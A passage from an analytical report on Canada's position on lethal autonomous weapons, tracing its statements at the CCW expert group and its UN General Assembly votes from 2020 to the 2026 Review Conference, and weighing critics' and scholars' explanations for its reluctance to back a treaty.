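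The criticism that Canada was silent is accurate for September 2020 and April 2022, but not for 2021, when Canada spoke at every session and submitted papers. Project Ploughshares had a stronger case when it criticized the content of Canada's contributions, which it described as a few vague statements with little response to other states. "Never implemented" is also slightly too strong, since Canada told other governments in its commentary that it wanted a ban, but it took no known step towards negotiating one. Of the tasks Project Ploughshares had set in 2020, the commentary partly addressed one, by giving a broad meaning to "appropriate human involvement".

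### Explanations for the weak follow-through

The pandemic and Russia's objections delayed formal decisions, but other states kept working, so the pandemic explains little of Canada's limited follow-through. Germany held virtual events in April and November 2020, and Project Ploughshares found that Canada made no "meaningful contribution" at either. Meanwhile, Canada was promoting the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative on responsible AI whose council it chaired.

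A shortage of staff or expertise is harder to rule out. Project Ploughshares reported that the defence department had sent a few experts to the last meetings before the pandemic, but that they mainly observed. It thought the government should have used the online meetings to train more diplomats and policymakers. But in 2021 the government drafted two national papers and helped write others with its allies, so it had enough staff to sign the Swiss paper.

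The positions of Canada's allies are a better explanation. Project Ploughshares pointed in particular to the United States, which wanted a flexible code of conduct and was building weapons with greater autonomy. Canada and the United States also run North American air defence together through NORAD, whose American commander wanted to use new AI capabilities. Australia, another co-sponsor, had rejected the phrase "human control" in 2019. This helps explain why Canada joined the six-state proposal, but it does not fully explain why Canada stayed off the other one, since New Zealand and two NATO members, Belgium and Luxembourg, sponsored it.

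Project Ploughshares also suggested that the foreign and defence departments disagreed, with defence "perhaps keener to keep its options open". That is plausible, but the article's main evidence is what the American commander of NORAD said, and no public document from either Canadian department shows such a dispute. A defence department programme paid for the brief by Okello and Niazi, which urged Canada to agree with like-minded governments on a timetable for treaty negotiations. However, a research grant is not evidence of the department's own view.

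The government explained in the commentary that it considered the CCW the right forum because the major military powers belonged to it, and that it wanted a better common understanding before states chose an outcome. This is a serious argument, because a treaty without those powers might achieve little. But waiting for them all to agree could keep the discussion going indefinitely, as Russia had just shown. Within a year, Canada also stopped following its own advice to seek a common understanding first, when it asked states to adopt the good practices. It could answer that the six-state text was "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and so left a treaty possible.

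Project Ploughshares mainly blamed a lack of "consistent political will". In *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Craig Martin later described the policy as "studied ambiguity", which suggests it was more deliberate. He wrote that Canada participated substantively in the GGE and supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but avoided concrete support for new binding obligations. Neglect describes 2020 well, but Martin's description is more convincing for 2021 and 2022, because by then Canada had put its support for a ban and its reluctance to call for one in the same document.

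## UN votes, the draft treaty text and the November 2026 conference

Canada did not join the Swiss paper in Geneva in 2022, but that autumn it supported a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York. According to Stop Killer Robots (2023), 70 states joined the statement, and it prepared the way for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so Russia could not block a text there the way it could in Geneva. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind its members, and a government risks little by voting for one.

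### Canada's votes at the General Assembly

In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Canada voted in favour. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and Canada sent its own in 2024. That submission, *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called the resolution "the appropriate progression" of the 2022 statement and said 163 other states had supported it. Including Canada, that makes 164, the number of states Stop Killer Robots counted in favour in an earlier committee vote.

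Canada voted yes again on 2 December 2024, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). So did 165 other states, including the United States and Canada's four other partners in the March 2022 proposal. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Because support was so broad, Canada's vote is little evidence of whether it wanted a treaty. The vote led to consultations in New York in May 2025 that were open to every UN member, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Canada among the speakers.

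The 2025 vote is more informative because the United States changed sides. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December, called on CCW members to work towards completing a draft set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Canada is not among the states that opposed the text or abstained, so it almost certainly voted yes.

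The Assembly also voted separately on the paragraph about future negotiations, which passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives those totals but not how each state voted, so Canada may have supported the resolution but abstained on its most important paragraph. Canada did not sponsor the resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Austria and 30 other sponsors, including Canada's NATO ally Belgium. A further resolution won 163 votes in committee in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but it is unclear whether Canada voted for it.

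In Geneva in 2023, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on existing humanitarian law. Canada was probably a sponsor, but the evidence is inconclusive. It had joined the United States in the 2022 proposal, and Martin credits it with work on a "regulatory architecture" based on humanitarian law, a phrase that would fit the draft articles well.

### The legal argument in Canada's 2024 submission

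In its 2024 submission, Canada explained how it could oppose fully autonomous weapons without asking for a treaty against them. As in its 2021 commentary, it started from the premise that such weapons already break humanitarian law, which in its view requires some degree of human involvement and accountability. It again defined the weapons by their lack of "appropriate human involvement", which makes them unlawful by definition. It said it opposed them partly because responsibility for their decisions would be hard to trace.

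Canada then acknowledged that a treaty was one option, but said it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" in the existing framework a new treaty would fill. A treaty banning a weapon seems to add nothing if the law already forbids that weapon.

These positions are consistent. Opposing the weapons committed Canada only to obeying law it already accepted, whereas a treaty would commit it to a new text whose content nobody yet knew. Canada could keep opposing the weapons indefinitely while waiting for someone to show it a gap in existing law.

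The problem, as in 2021, is that states had not agreed on what "appropriate" means, and Canada was still asking them to. Until they do, two governments can both accept that fully autonomous weapons are illegal and still disagree about whether the Harpy is one. Canada had itself described this gap in the existing framework.

Filling such gaps is also a normal use of a treaty. The CCW's full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". General humanitarian law already condemned such effects, but states still wrote protocols to settle which weapons to restrict and how. Canada could reply that negotiators who start too early will copy the word "appropriate" into the treaty without defining it. That is a fair reason to settle its meaning first, but not to doubt the purpose of a treaty.

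Canada again relied on its national legal reviews to keep humans involved. These reviews do not bind other states, so another government can approve the same weapon under a looser idea of human involvement. Canada also offered a list of principles for states to agree on, the first of which restates the existing ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

Canada weakens its point about responsibility by also saying in its submission that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a human subordinate or a machine. On that view, a commander who releases a fully autonomous weapon is accountable for what it does. Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former national security lawyer, makes a similar argument in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) and considers the existing laws of war adequate. Martin reports that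 the International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of legal scholars disagree, arguing that weapons with little or no human control cannot comply with the law in all circumstances and that states therefore need new rules for them. Canada accepts much of that premise but does not conclude that new rules are needed.

### The rolling text and its supporters

By then the GGE had started work on a text that could become a treaty. In November 2023 CCW members told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch noted in *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented successive versions of a draft that delegates called the rolling text. It combined prohibitions with regulations, and states could support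 its content without agreeing on whether it would bind them.

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 the number of supporting states had grown to 76, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the convention's parties, but under the consensus rule a majority could not open negotiations.

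In July 2026, Martin published a policy brief urging Canada to become a supporter, so it was evidently not one then. Four states joined the list of supporters at the GGE's last session, which began on 31 August. Canada could have been among them, but no announcement of this has been found.

Canada's statements in late 2025 gave no sign that it would seek a ban. The Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, said that Canada was "encouraged by progress" in the GGE and that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law, but did not mention a ban or a treaty. It also complained of "procedural blockages" in the CCW, and Canada encountered one the next month. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the members' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Canada therefore had to submit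 its speech as a working paper.

The Government of Canada (2025) praised the GGE's "incremental progress" and called for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold humanitarian law. Canada was now using the campaigners' phrase, but the words "where it is required" left open when the law requires such control. Canada was bolder about incendiary weapons, suggesting that CCW members consider whether the existing protocol was still adequate. It had found that question hard to answer for autonomous weapons.

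### Whether Canada sat on the sidelines

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told the House of Commons defence committee that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" in these talks and had not "really contributed much". In her testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, she pointed to a lack of resources and capacity in the foreign and defence departments. Project Ploughshares' *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* describes Canada as "mostly quiet" at the UN, though active on AI regulation at home and with individual partners.

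Martin gives Canada more credit, citing its working papers for the GGE, including one on algorithmic bias. Canada also said in 2024 that resolution 78/241 could have gone further on bias, such as gender bias, in the development of these weapons.

Attendance and speaking records support Martin, at least for 2026. Automated Decision Research counted 49 countries that spoke at the March session, for themselves or for a group, and Canada was one of 26 that did so at least five times. This suggests its delegation was not short of people. The count does not show whether Canada's statements were useful, and both critics thought Canada could do much more.

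Martin's main argument for a change of policy was that the rolling text already matched Canada's stated positions on human control and humanitarian law. If so, Canada could have supported negotiations without changing those positions, and its hesitation had more to do with accepting binding obligations. He called Canada's ambiguity "understandable" but thought the time for it had passed, because the GGE's mandate was about to expire and many saw the November conference as the CCW's last chance.

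Mines Action Canada had reached the same view a year earlier. Its executive director, Erin Hunt, told the GGE in September 2025 that she agreed with the 42 states and that it was time to start negotiating. In the statement, which Mines Action Canada published, she left governments to choose between the CCW and "another body". Canada had shown no interest in another body, and in its 2024 submission it singled out the resolution's description of the GGE as the "central and unique forum" for the subject.

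### Human control in Canadian defence policy

Canada could ban the weapons at home without other states' agreement. In October 2023 Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, presented a petition asking the government to prohibit their development, importation and use in Canada and to take a leading role in writing international rules through the General Assembly. According to the record on openparliament.ca, she did not think the subject had come up in the House before, although members had asked written questions about it in 2014 and 2018. Mines Action Canada renewed the call for a national law in June 2026, after the government published a civilian AI strategy that contained little about defence.

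Canada limits its military's use of AI through policy, not law. The military's AI strategy allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses, but says that "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". This normally means that an operator authorises each use of force, and it is a much clearer rule than "appropriate human involvement". If Canada proposed it as an international standard, it would answer its own question about where to draw the line. A defence department spokesperson told Reevely that human involvement lets people challenge biased data and hold a decision-maker accountable.

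The rule applies only to Canada's own forces, and a later government can change it without a vote in Parliament. Project Ploughshares had earlier asked whether a "red line" the military had mentioned was official policy and whether all commanders understood it the same way. Marijan also warned that having a human in the loop may not be enough. She told Reevely that AI can suggest more targets than people have time to assess, and that Israel's forces went from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day.

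The United States, Canada's closest ally, was moving in the opposite direction. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Daniel Araya of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Canadian think tank that published Martin's brief, considered the automation of war inevitable because AI is too fast for humans to mediate. If he is right, Canadian forces may one day have to choose between following their rule and keeping pace with American forces. Araya concluded that Canada should help broker international limits. That makes sense for a country that wants to keep its rule, since the rule is less of a disadvantage if other armies have to follow it too.

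### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. After talks among nearly 130 countries, it agreed by consensus on a set of elements, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. CCW members had to decide at their Review Conference in November what to do with the elements.

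They set out their aims at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). New Zealand wanted to move from deliberation to negotiating binding rules. France hoped for a new mandate to discuss a future instrument, and the United States hoped for a mandate that would build on the GGE's results. Russia was willing only to continue discussing separate questions, and argued that full compliance with existing law was the answer to problems with conventional weapons. This argument resembled the doubt Canada had expressed in 2024, although Canada had left open the possibility of a treaty.

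Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. Canada did not join them. The conference opened on 16 November and was still deadlocked on the 20th, its scheduled last day, after Russia in particular had slowed the talks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weakened final agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

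On 21 November the members agreed to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short (BNN Bloomberg, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable, because members had agreed to work on an accord, which they had refused to do in 2021, but a declaration with no legal force could still satisfy the wording.

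No record of what Canada said at the conference has been found, so it is not known whether Canada supported the seven states' proposal, opposed it or stayed silent. The members decided by consensus, so Canada at least did not block the result, which was compatible with its position in its 2021 commentary.
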